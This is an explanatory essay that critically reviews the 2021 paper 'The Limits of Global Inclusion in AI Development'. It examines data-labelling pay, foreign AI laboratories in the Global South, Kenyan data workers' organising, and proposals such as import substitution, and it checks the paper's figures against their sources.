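# "The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development": Participation and the Redistribution of Power

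## What does the paper argue, and what was it answering?

Countries differ greatly in how much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) they build, own and profit from. Modern AI systems learn from large collections of data. Making them takes computing power, capital and trained researchers, and a few countries and companies have most of all three. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2025) reports that private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, nearly twelve times the figure for China. Its map of the world's top 500 supercomputers shows almost none in Africa. Western institutions have responded to this imbalance partly by including more people from poorer countries, hiring workers and opening laboratories and data centres there.

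*The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021), a short paper by Alan Chan, Chinasa T. Okolo, Zachary Terner and Angelina Wang, argues that inclusion alone would not reduce inequality and calls for more attention to the redistribution of power. All four had studied at North American institutions and were then based at them. They acknowledge that this narrows their perspective and leaves out voices they had not heard.

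Chan and his co-authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2021. That month they also presented it at a workshop called "Reframing Diversity in AI: Representation, Inclusion and Power", held online on 9 February alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The workshop volume, CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Reframing Diversity in AI* (2021), came out five days later. Its five editors all worked at IBM, which ran research laboratories in poorer countries, one of the paper's subjects. The organisers' call for papers, on EasyChair's *RDAI-2021* page, invited people to frame and implement "inclusive solutions". In response, Chan and his co-authors described what such solutions leave undone. Yadira, a software developer from rural Mexico who spoke on an invited panel, made a similar point in *Highlighting the social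 structures and power dynamics*. She argued that bringing in more Black, Latinx and Indigenous people is a step forward, but that the same structures will go on hindering technologies that start from other realities.

### Which countries are in the Global South?

"Global South" here means the economically poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania, many of them former colonies. *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) traces the phrase to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. It spread in the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by income per head. A common United Nations boundary includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand).

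That boundary includes China and India, which are the hard cases. Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term "Global South". One, at a government research organisation in South Africa, described China as a power that builds Africa's internet cables and then reminds Africans that it is one of them: "their Global South and our Global South is not the same". A Brazilian interviewee objected that the term can end up representing white elites in São Paulo or Cape Town. These objections deserve attention, but they don't measure wider opinion, because the sample is small and the interviewers could only speak to people in English.

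Some writers now prefer "Global Majority", including one of the paper's authors (Okolo and Raji 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). The South African interviewee thought the phrase was used mainly by scholars who had moved to the Global North. The new name does not settle whether China belongs in the group, which matters a good deal for the evidence behind the 2021 paper.

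### The 2020 ranking

"The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development" starts from Gleb Chuvpilo's ranking of countries and institutions by the number of papers they published at the 2020 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Chuvpilo divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper by three people in the United States and one in Kenya would add 0.75 to the first country's total and 0.25 to the second's. None of the top ten countries was in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia. The highest-ranked country from those regions was Vietnam, in 27th place. Eight of the top ten institutions were American.

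Okolo (2023) repeats these figures in *Addressing global inequity in AI development*, a chapter that reworks the paper, and adds that no African or Latin American institution appeared in the lists of the top 100 universities and top 100 companies. She grants that conference papers are only one metric. Other metrics give different results for India, which ranked 17th on the Global AI Index of the news company Tortoise Media and third on a Stanford ranking. The regions in the comparison are also loosely chosen. They leave out South Asia, but Okolo elsewhere in the chapter describes India as part of Southeast Asia, so a reader can't tell which region, if any, includes India.

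China has since overtaken the United States in the number of authors at NeurIPS. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview*, which counts authors by the country of their affiliation, lists 4,067 for the United States and 1,036 for China. Its *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States, with Singapore sixth. Seven of the eight institutions with the most authors in 2025 are Chinese, counting one in Hong Kong, up from one in 2020. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed the accepted papers of 2024 and 2025 and also found that China had overtaken every other region and was growing fastest.

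By the United Nations definition, a Global South country, China, now leads the field, and the statement that no Southeast Asian country is in the top ten no longer holds for NeurIPS. China and Singapore are exceptions, though, and no African, Latin American or South Asian country is among the eight that Paper Copilot lists for either year. In research on bias in AI, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors in the United States and 64 in India, the largest contributor among the under-represented regions. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues looked at three premier conferences from 2006 to 2025 and found low- and middle-income countries clearly under-represented, more so in recent years. They use the World Bank's income groups, which class China as upper-middle-income, so the worsening in recent years presumably concerns the countries below it.

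China's rise shows that the concentration of 2020 was not fixed. It also gives some support to the paper's preference for domestic research over posts in foreign companies, because the institutions at the top of the 2025 list are China's own universities and academy. But a ranking cannot show how much foreign laboratories or foreign training helped.

### The argument in steps

The authors do not number their premises. Set out in order, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

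1. Wealth tends to accumulate where it already is, so those best placed to profit from AI are those who already have the most economic power.
2. People who design AI systems from above, without knowledge of the place of use, tend to produce systems that fit badly and can do harm.
3. The inclusion on offer to the Global South mostly gives people roles, such as labelling data or staffing a foreign company's laboratory, with little control over the systems and little share of the profit.
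4. Inclusion of this kind therefore leaves the inequality in place, and AI may widen it.
5. More effort should therefore go into redistributing power.

The claim about bad fit is empirical, and it is the easiest premise to check case by case. Okolo's examples of harm are misdiagnoses, denied loans and wrong crop yields. She cites work by Sambasivan and colleagues on India, where several people often share a device. A single record may then mix the behaviour of a whole household, and a Western definition of fairness between individuals loses its meaning. Some of the other evidence fits the claim less well. The 2021 paper and the 2023 chapter both cite, among other cases, a Google photo application that tagged two Black people as gorillas and American state governments whose automated systems trapped citizens in bureaucracy. These cases show designers harming people whose lives they did not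 understand, but they happened inside a rich country, so they do not show that distance between countries is the cause.

Whether the available roles lack control and profit is also a factual question that depends on what data workers earn and who manages the laboratories.

The premise about accumulation can be stated as a plain economic tendency, but the authors explain the present gap through colonial history, drawing largely on Andre Gunder Frank's *Capitalism and Underdevelopment in Latin America* (1967) and Walter Rodney's *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972). On this account, European powers took labour, resources and economic surplus from their colonies and subordinated the colonies' development to their own, so poverty in these regions results from their relationship with the rich countries rather than from a late start.

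If poorer countries are merely behind, more jobs and training in AI companies ought to help them catch up, and inclusion may only need time. But if their relationship with richer countries drains value from them, bringing more people into it could increase the drain. This idea is behind Okolo's comparison of data labelling with colonial resource extraction. Readers unconvinced by Rodney and Frank can still accept the conclusion, but they will want direct evidence that the gains from AI work leave the countries where people do it. The paper also acknowledges exceptions to accumulation, such as South Korea, whose income per head was far below the American level in the 1960s and had come much closer by 2000.

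The last step of the argument is logically the weakest. Even if present forms of inclusion fail, it does not follow that redistributing power would succeed, or that anyone with power would agree to it. The paper also never defines "redistribution of power," so readers have to infer its meaning from the proposals, which range from local managers to a state-backed domestic industry.

### Participation-washing

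The suspicion of inclusion had a recent source in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which warned researchers against "participation-washing". Chan and his co-authors take this to mean treating the mere fact that somebody took part in a project as proof that the project is legitimate. Sloane and colleagues had seen this elsewhere, for instance in international development, where powerful agencies manufacture the consent of local communities and then claim it as participation. Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation in machine learning.

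- **Participation as work** covers everyone whose activity feeds a system, often without consent, credit or pay. ImageNet, a collection of millions of images that laid the foundations for modern image recognition, depended on hundreds of thousands of photographers and on workers who labelled the pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.
- **Participation as consultation** is brief and occasional. City planners hold a workshop with residents, sometimes because the city will not issue a permit without one, and may then ignore what the residents said.
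- **Participation as justice** means a long partnership from which both sides benefit. The examples include the network Data for Black Lives and a residents' association in Brooklyn that organised against a technology its members had reason to fear.

Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage the long partnerships, because a technology company makes money by selling one system in many places at little extra cost, but has to build a new partnership in each place. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) later made the same point in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build many applications. They argue that when a model is intended for nearly every use, no particular community can do much to shape it.

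Chan and his co-authors added the question of inequality between countries. Data labelling fits easily into the category of participation as work, but the job of a salaried researcher at a foreign company's laboratory in Accra is harder to classify. The job is skilled, paid and lasting, yet it may give the researcher no say in the company's strategy.

### Arnstein's ladder

The underlying idea is about fifty years older than either paper. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* sorted American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes by how much power they gave poor residents. Neither Sloane's group nor Chan's cites her, but Suresh and colleagues note that the three kinds of participation form a similar gradation.

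Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the people who take part. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism, because residents hear, speak and eventually advise while officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain power only on the top three rungs. They negotiate over decisions in a partnership, have the dominant say in a programme under delegated power, and run it under citizen control.

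She gave New Haven as an example of what this took. A residents' corporation there held eleven of the 21 seats on the planning board and received $110,000 of a $117,000 federal planning grant, which it could use to hire its own experts. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities in the federal Model Cities programme shared any significant power, and in all but one of those, the pressure to do so came from angry residents, not city hall.

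Arnstein's most useful remark for the AI debate, made in passing, is that a programme can employ poor people on any of the eight rungs, because those in charge may hire them for their skills, to placate them or to co-opt them. By the same reasoning, the number of Ghanaians or Kenyans on an AI company's payroll doesn't show how much power they have. Arnstein still saw some value in the lower rungs, since consultation alone changed a plan in Denver. Planners there had assumed that residents needed lessons in how to shop, but the residents explained that the overpriced local stores also gave credit and cashed cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

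### How strong is the thesis?

Arnstein defines real participation as "the redistribution of power". Chan and his co-authors distinguish redistribution from inclusion, and their abstract calls for more focus on redistributing power, "rather than just on including underrepresented groups". They do not dismiss inclusion or say that companies should stop hiring in the Global South, and several of their own proposals are forms of inclusion, such as training data labellers to build models and promoting local staff into management. They warn that unless opportunities to lead AI development are spread more justly, the future may hold only AI systems that suit their surroundings badly and deepen inequality.

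This makes the paper easier to agree with than its title suggests, but also harder to test. The paper says at one point that "true inclusion" requires under-represented people at every rank of a company, including upper management. Inclusion in that sense already covers much of what it elsewhere calls redistribution, so a defender could count any scheme that worked as redistribution and any that failed as mere inclusion.

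## How does inclusion fall short in data work and research laboratories?

Chan and colleagues base their argument on two kinds of AI work that companies had already taken to poorer countries, producing data and staffing research laboratories. For both, their general account is more reliable than their figures. Several figures are wrong or measure something other than what they take them to measure, and one of these mistakes somewhat weakens the argument.

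### Pictures of bridegrooms

An image classifier learns what a bridegroom looks like from pictures people have labelled "bridegroom". If most of the pictures come from a few countries, the classifier will probably do worse on bridegrooms from elsewhere. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, tested this on ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections that many developers use. They could identify the country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. Of these, 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe, with almost a third from the United States alone. China and India, the two most populous countries, supplied 1% and 2%. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet came from the United States.

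The researchers, who worked at Google, then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and came from their own communities. Programs trained on the two collections were far less likely to recognise the Hyderabad bridegrooms than those in the standard test pictures. The one trained on ImageNet tended to label them as chain mail, a kind of armour. The example in the 2021 paper comes from a further comparison by country, in which the program recognised American bridegrooms with high confidence but gave erratic results for Ethiopian and Pakistani ones. The real gap may have been wider, because the search tools used to gather the pictures rely on image classifiers and may have missed the hardest cases. These programs date from the 2010s, so the results don't show how well current models recognise bridegrooms from these countries.

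Chan and colleagues accept that a wider range of pictures and labellers has benefits. One reason, given in the 2023 chapter, is that labellers bring stereotypes to the task and a varied group is less likely to share the same ones. But the improvement benefits whoever owns the model. A labeller in Nairobi who correctly labels a picture of a Kenyan wedding is paid for the task and often doesn't know which product the label is for. The company decides what to build, where to sell it and who gets the revenue, and it would keep that control even if its labellers came from fifty countries instead of two.

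The people in the pictures have even less control. Companies and researchers often collect images without asking the people who appear in them, even when the images are pornographic, and in 2021 no large, successful scheme paid people for the continued use of their data. "The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development" questions whether payment would be enough, because it leaves open whether anyone should collect the data at all. Outsiders often supply the pictures of poorer countries, sometimes with little understanding of what they show. The paper also cites colonial phrenologists, who measured colonized people's heads to justify ruling them. This part of the case rests on examples, since the paper gives no figures on how often collectors skip consent in the Global South.

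### What Mechanical Turk pays, and whom

The paper relies on *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), for its evidence on labellers' pay. Volunteers on Mechanical Turk installed a browser plug-in that logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average client offered over $11 an hour, but the clients who paid least posted far more of the work. Workers also spent unpaid time searching for tasks, doing tasks that clients rejected, and starting tasks they never submitted. Excluding this time raises the estimated median to $3.18 an hour.

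The 2021 paper gives the $2 figure as what "the workers themselves" made, right after a sentence on ImageNet. But ImageNet appeared in 2009, five years before the logs begin, so the figure describes the marketplace, not the people who labelled ImageNet. The slip is minor, since nobody suggests the marketplace paid well in 2009. A larger gap is that the paper uses American statistics because they were the easiest to find. Its suggestion that conditions in the Global South are "similar or worse" may well be right, but it is a guess.

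The paper also states that less than 2% of Mechanical Turk's workers come from the Global South. Its source, *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018), surveyed 39,461 workers over 28 months. Of the respondents, 75% were in the United States and 16% in India. The true Indian share was somewhat lower, because Indian workers were more willing to take the survey. No other country in the Global South reached 0.5%. The figure of less than 2% is therefore possible only if India is excluded from the Global South, but the paper's own discussion of laboratories includes it.

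Adding India back weakens the claim that the Global South is largely shut out of this marketplace. The paper blames that exclusion partly on Amazon's rules, which in 2020 allowed payment only into an American bank account or in gift cards. But the correction supports the main thesis, because it means India, a poorer country, was already well represented in work that paid a median of $2 an hour.

### Samasource's wages and accounts

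The paper's direct evidence from Africa concerns Samasource, a San Francisco organisation that employed more than 1,000 people in one Nairobi building. They traced the outlines of cars, road signs and lane markings to train self-driving cars to recognise them. The paper gives their pay as about $8 a day, citing a 2018 BBC report, *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars*, but that report gives around $9. Samasource recruited people who had been living on $2 a day or less. Its founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC that much higher wages would distort the local labour market and could push up the cost of housing and food. Such effects seem unlikely from raising the pay of about a thousand workers in a city of several million.

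The paper contrasts these wages with the $19 million that Samasource "made" in 2019, which it presents as part of a "massive profit disparity". That figure is revenue from 2018. ProPublica's *Leila Janah Foundation* page, which lists the organisation under its later name, has tax filings showing 2018 revenue of $19.19 million, expenses of $18.18 million and a surplus of $1.01 million. Revenue for 2019 was $0.85 million, presumably because the labelling business had moved to a separate company. The paper cited a page that is now Cause IQ's *Leila Janah Foundation*. That page gives the same tax number and lists the 2018 filing as received by the tax authority in December 2019, which may explain the wrong year. The 2023 chapter gives $25 million instead and correctly calls it revenue, but still uses it as an example of the "profits" of labelling companies.

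Samasource's surplus was too small to explain the gap that the paper describes. If the organisation had paid out the whole surplus to a thousand workers, each would have received about $1,000, a large addition to a yearly wage of roughly $2,400 (at $9 a day and 22 days a month) but far less than that gap. Pay inside the organisation was very unequal. Its two best-paid executives earned $277,000 and $244,000, each more than a hundred times a labeller's yearly wage. However, most of the profit must have gone to clients such as Google and Microsoft. The paper never estimates what a labelled picture was worth to them, so its claim that others capture most of the value is plausible but unmeasured.

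### Does labelling lead anywhere?

Chan and colleagues describe labelling as repetitive work that teaches no meaningful technical skills and offers "no room for upward mobility". The BBC reported that in Samasource's own survey of former employees, 84% had gone on to more formal work or higher education. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show how many would have done so anyway.

A randomised trial that appeared three months after the paper provides much better evidence. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 young people who had applied for a ten-day course at Sama, formerly Samasource. Of these, 286 were randomly assigned to take the course only, 548 to take it and be referred for a job at Sama, and 281 to receive neither.

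After two and a half years, the group with the job referral earned 37% more than the group that received nothing, and its unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower. Only about half of the referral group had ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was larger. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that earnings rose by 60% for women and 26% for men. Pay and benefits at Sama averaged $301 a month, about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

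People who had left Sama also had higher incomes, which Atkin and colleagues take as a sign that the experience was valuable in other work. This finding is less secure than the main one because workers partly choose when to leave, but it is still evidence against the idea that labelling does nothing for workers' later prospects.

Other results fit the paper's argument better. The course alone brought no lasting gain. After 16 months, people who took only the course were earning less than those who had received nothing, apparently because they were holding out for digital jobs that did not come. Their new skills were worth little unless Sama hired them. The trial did not measure whether labellers went on to build models or gained any say in the company.

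Atkin and colleagues' trial compares labellers with similar young people who did not get the job, while Chan and colleagues' paper compares them with the companies that profit from their work. A labeller can be much better off than those young people and still receive a tiny share of the profits. Much of the disagreement over inclusion is about which comparison matters.

### Kenyan data workers since 2025

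Sama's employees in the trial had contracts, health care and pensions. Many other data workers do not, and WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes that there is little empirical data on what they earn. Most of the recent evidence is testimony, much of it from people campaigning for change.

Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, says in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that a labeller could work a full month, receive no pay and "not have anybody to report that to". The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP (2025) about spending whole days outlining the wounds of dead people in photographs, with no mental health support. Kenya has no law on data annotation. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes a moderator whose employer, a large American outsourcing firm, repeatedly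 put her "on the bench" for months without a stable income.

Fairwork, an Oxford project that assesses companies against minimum standards, scrutinises even the better employers. Its follow-up assessment of Sama's sites in Kenya and Uganda (Fairwork, 2025) describes data work in general as often insecure, badly paid and poorly protected.

The biggest change since 2021 is that the workers have organised. Kanyugi and nine others formed a collective at the end of 2023. According to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, they wanted to form a trade union but found this difficult in Kenya, so they founded the association in early 2025 instead. The founders had trained thousands of labellers and still had their contact details. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports 339 members in the first week, and within months there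 were 800. Most keep their membership secret because they fear reprisals from the platforms, a sign of how little power they have so far.

The association and five other groups took their demands to the 2026 International Labour Conference in Geneva, as The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026) reports. Governments were due to negotiate a global treaty on platform work at the conference. *Gig Workers in Kenya Struggle With Unsafe Conditions and Falling Earnings* (Olage, 2026) summarises a Human Rights Watch study, timed for the talks, that found low pay, unsafe conditions and weak legal protection across Kenya's platforms. Kinyua complains that people usually take "platform workers" to mean drivers and delivery riders, so a treaty may not help labellers much unless it names them.

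Organised workers still depend on clients who can leave. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents a survey of Kenyan data workers' pay and conditions that the association helped to run while Meta was withdrawing from the country. Developers of language models now also pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write and grade answers, which takes more skill than outlining cars. This could bring better jobs to graduates in Nairobi or favour countries that already have more specialists. Like labellers, these specialists are paid for their work but normally get no share in the model.

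### Sixty-two laboratories

Research posts are a harder test for the paper, because they are skilled and well paid. Its main source here is a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Heston and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity*, found 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in October 2019. Of these, 42 (68%) were outside the United States, but 68% of AI staff were inside it. The paper concludes that the foreign offices are "half as populated on average" as the domestic ones. The sum gives a different answer:

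| | United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 20 | 42 |
| Share of AI staff | 68% | 32% |
| Share of AI staff per laboratory | 3.4% | 0.76% |

Dividing 0.76 by 3.4 gives 0.22, so an average foreign laboratory would have about 22% of the staff of an average American one. The paper's "half" is the ratio of the two totals, 32 to 68, which does not adjust for there being twice as many laboratories abroad. The correct figure shows a larger imbalance, which strengthens the paper's argument.

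Neither number is very reliable, however. The laboratories belong to four companies, but the staff figures also cover Amazon and Apple, for which Heston and Zwetsloot could find no public laboratories. "AI staff" means anyone at those companies whose LinkedIn profile listed at least one of 46 AI skills, whether or not they worked in a laboratory. LinkedIn is also less popular in many countries than in the United States, so the figures may undercount foreign staff. For the paper's "half" to be right, the companies would need about 2.2 times as many foreign AI staff as LinkedIn shows. An undercount that large seems unlikely among employees of American technology companies, but the 22% is still only a rough indication.

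"Abroad" also includes Britain, France, Israel and Canada. China, India and Africa together had about a quarter of the laboratories. Africa had four, in Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, and Latin America had none. The 2021 paper repeats that South America had none, shortly after saying that the region's AI research centres were limited to Brazil. It also lists a laboratory in Johannesburg that is not among CSET's four African laboratories. Heston and Zwetsloot counted a general research site only if the company described a systematic AI programme there, so the paper's list may rest on a looser definition. The contradiction is careless, but a laboratory or two in Brazil would not change the overall distribution much.

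The paper omits better evidence for its thesis that appears in the CSET report. About 85% of the laboratories in North America and Europe did some basic research. In most other places, including India, a large majority concentrated on applied research or product development. Google's laboratory in Ghana, which did both basic and applied research, was an exception. Poorer regions had fewer foreign laboratories, and those laboratories were more likely to apply ideas than to look for new ones.

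More recent statistics cover all research and development, not just AI. ITIF's *Patterns of US-based Firms' Foreign R&D Investments* (2025) reports that American firms invested $73.1 billion in research abroad in 2013 and have increased that spending since. AmCham EU's *Transatlantic Economy 2026* (2026) puts R&D spending by American companies' foreign affiliates at $81.7 billion in 2023, with 53% of it in Europe. Canada, Israel, Japan and the entire Global South shared the rest. AI research may follow a different pattern, but these totals don't suggest that companies have generally moved their research to poorer countries.

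### How companies found laboratories

Companies set up the laboratories in CSET's count by buying start-ups, as Microsoft did with Maluuba in Montreal, by forming partnerships with universities or other institutions, as IBM did with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, or by hiring and relocating staff themselves. Chan and colleagues argue that the first two methods favour places already rich in technology, because a company can only buy a start-up where start-ups exist, and usually picks a university that is already a leader.

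The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't apply to most laboratories. The paper leaves out that hiring and relocation was "by far the most common" method of setting up a laboratory, according to Heston and Zwetsloot. The conclusion still holds, because companies that do their own hiring also go where trained people are. Facebook's chief technology officer said so, and 38% of the regions with a laboratory also had one of the world's top 50 universities for AI. Lower salaries attract companies too, but analysts doubted that savings alone would persuade a company to open a laboratory without good local researchers.

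Poorer countries need trained researchers to attract laboratories, but training them requires laboratories and universities. "The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development" (2021) traces the shortage of universities to colonial rule and adds that stereotypes may lead investors to overestimate the risk of investing in these countries. It cites Google's investment in infrastructure, training and start-ups in Ghana as an exception.

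### Who leads them

"The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development" finds local people "sorely lacking" among the leaders and staff of laboratories in the Global South. It cites two laboratory heads as evidence. The head of Google's laboratory in Accra came from Senegal and had joined from Facebook's research group in California. The head of Microsoft's new laboratory in Nairobi had previously worked at Microsoft's laboratory in India and, before that, for Xerox in France. Two directors cannot establish a general shortage, and the paper gives no figures for other staff.

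The Accra example also supports the opposite view. The 2023 chapter treats the director's move as a notable return to a continent that has lost many of its doctors and engineers. Foreign laboratories can also keep people in their home countries. A Microsoft representative told Heston and Zwetsloot that the company had hired some people in China and India whom it would have hired in the United States if they had been able to get visas.

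China provides the best argument that inclusion of this kind can eventually shift power. One industry expert quoted by Heston and Zwetsloot believed that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later without Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft disputes this and says China would have reached the same point anyway. If the expert is right, a foreign laboratory helped train the researchers of a future rival, although China also had universities, capital and a large domestic market that Ghana and Kenya lack. Counting laboratories is not enough to tell whether the same could happen there. That depends largely on who owns the research and who may use it, which Heston and Zwetsloot leave as questions for later work.

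## What would redistributing power consist of?

Chan and colleagues end by proposing three ways to shift control over AI: support for grassroots research communities, paths for labellers and local staff to advance, and a state policy of developing AI domestically. The proposals differ greatly in how much power they would shift and who would gain it.

### Researchers who organise themselves

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, fits the thesis best. Chan and colleagues quote its website: "Masakhane are not just annotators or translators. We are researchers." Its members will put outsiders in touch with annotators, but they refuse to support projects in which Africans only supply data or consume products. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto and colleagues, 2020) describes how speakers of African languages, some without formal training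 in the field, collected texts, trained translation models and judged the results, producing benchmarks for more than 30 languages. They also did the labelling, but they ran the project themselves.

The other groups mostly teach and connect people. Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa organise conferences and workshops and develop curricula for African researchers. Khipu trains aspiring researchers in Latin America. Black in AI, which has members worldwide, supports Black students through graduate school and has helped more Black scholars publish at NeurIPS.

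The African and Latin American groups were less than five years old in 2021, and Chan and his co-authors admit that their effect was hard to measure. The groups clearly widen the circle of people who do research, but they have much less control over money and computers, and the Indaba's sponsors have included Google and Microsoft. The paper advises large companies to work with such groups and adopt their values, which relies on the companies' goodwill. Training can also lead to emigration. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, so some of the people a community trains will strengthen laboratories in richer countries.

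### From labelling to management

"The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development" calls for better pay and conditions for labellers, and for education that would let them work on the models themselves. Where local people already build models, it recommends that employers bring them into management and strategic decisions. Local managers would then be more likely to hire and promote other local people, so one round of promotions could lead to more.

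In the randomised trial at Sama, training without a job brought no lasting gain, which suggests that teaching labellers to build models will help them little unless employers want model builders in Nairobi. Companies that went there for cheap labelling may not. The paper gives them little reason to create these jobs beyond the claim that local knowledge makes better systems. Local management would also have limited power, because the head of a subsidiary can choose projects and staff while headquarters still sets the budget and keeps the profit.

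### Import substitution and South Korea

The most ambitious proposal is an AI version of import substitution industrialisation, a policy of replacing imports with domestic production. Chan and colleagues argue by analogy with economic development, citing several economists who link South Korea's catch-up with the United States to import substitution, among them Ha-Joon Chang, whose examples are the electronics company Samsung and the steelmaker POSCO. They conclude that a poorer country should build its own AI industry, because the returns on foreign systems are not reinvested at home.

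The policy rests on the "infant industry" argument. A new firm has high costs because it is small and inexperienced, and established foreign competitors can undersell it before it learns. The state therefore protects or subsidises the firm until it can compete unaided.

Suppose a country's hospitals buy a million hours of speech transcription a year from a foreign company at $1 an hour, and a domestic firm has to charge $1.50. If the state makes the hospitals buy locally, they pay an extra $500,000 a year. After four years the domestic firm's price falls to $0.80, and the hospitals start saving $200,000 a year. They then need ten years to recover the extra $2 million they paid, before interest. But if the foreign price has meanwhile dropped to $0.50, the hospitals are still overpaying. Prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen quickly, so falling foreign prices are a serious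 problem for an infant AI industry.

For AI, Chan and his co-authors suggest three instruments:

- state investment in AI education and in infrastructure such as internet access
- funding for domestic organisations that develop AI
- limits on how far foreign companies may take part in, or profit from, AI activity in the country

"The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development" calls for money to go to research and model building, which it describes as high-productivity work, rather than to data labelling. Countries would still need to absorb foreign technology and expertise while developing their own.

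They also write that import substitution needs sufficient agricultural input, skilled people, careful management of foreign reserves, and a state able to coordinate with private firms. Without these it can fail, and a country can even de-industrialise. The paper doesn't work out what each condition would mean for AI, but some implications are easy to see. Advanced chips are imports that a country has to pay for in foreign currency. Skills and infrastructure are also scarce in many places. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

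The larger weakness is the paper's reading of Korean history. South Korea did protect its home market, but from the 1960s its government also pushed firms hard to export. Exports grew from about 3% of national output in 1960 to roughly 30% by 1980. In *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), the World Bank credited export promotion with much of the region's success and doubted that favouring particular industries had generally worked. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden is more favourable to the state's role but stresses that Korean firms received subsidies in return for meeting performance standards, often export targets.

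These accounts disagree about how much the protection helped, but exports are central to both. Exporting gave Korean firms a much larger market than their own country offered, and it gave the government a way to test which firms deserved further support. The 2021 paper expects mature industries to compete internationally, but it has no equivalent of the export target. Without one, a ministry that funds a national language model and then makes public offices use it would have little way of knowing whether the model is any good.

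Korea's route may also be harder to follow now. Its early exports included textiles and wigs made with cheap labour. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may reverse development strategies based on low labour costs. If they are right, poorer countries have more reason to enter high-productivity work early, as the paper urges, but they have fewer of the factory exports that helped Korea pay for its entry.

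Korea also doesn't fit the paper's account of colonialism well. It was a Japanese colony until 1945, and it later grew rich through close trade with Japan and the United States. Ties with richer countries evidently don't always drain wealth from a poorer one, and much depends on the terms its government can set.

### The gap between the thesis and the remedies

Of the three remedies, only import substitution, a national industrial policy, goes beyond inclusion. None of them transfers wealth or ownership from rich countries to poor ones. Limits on foreign profits come closest, since they would keep some revenue in the country where people use the system. The 2021 paper uses the phrase "redistribution of power" only in its abstract, and its conclusion ends with a hope for the "global inclusion of AI".

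A more charitable reading starts from the paper's concern with who gets to lead AI development. If power means leading, then a country that trains its own researchers and funds its own firms has gained power, even if it received no money from abroad. I think this reading is too generous only if one expects "redistribution" to have its usual economic meaning.

This reading does not specify who inside the country gains power. A national AI policy gives power first to ministries and the firms they choose. For a labeller in Nairobi, a Kenyan company could replace an American one while the pay and contract stay the same.

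Okolo's 2023 reworking, which she wrote alone, drops import substitution. She keeps the grassroots communities and the routes out of labelling, and adds research and design to the roles that labellers should be able to reach. The cut seems to have been late or hasty, because the conclusion still refers to a discussion of how AI could speed up development in disadvantaged regions, and the references still list the works on Korean and African industrialisation. The only mention of state investment is a remark that top research institutions will be hard to establish without money from local governments and private entities. She doesn't explain the change. Without the industrial policy, the chapter's remedies are all forms of inclusion, so they fall further short of the problem she diagnoses than the 2021 remedies did.

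### Sharing computers, data and proceeds

Other schemes would move resources across borders, most obviously computing power. Okolo and Raji report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and they cite a 2024 forecast that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a "Compute North", whose governments have priority access to advanced chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" that has to rent them.

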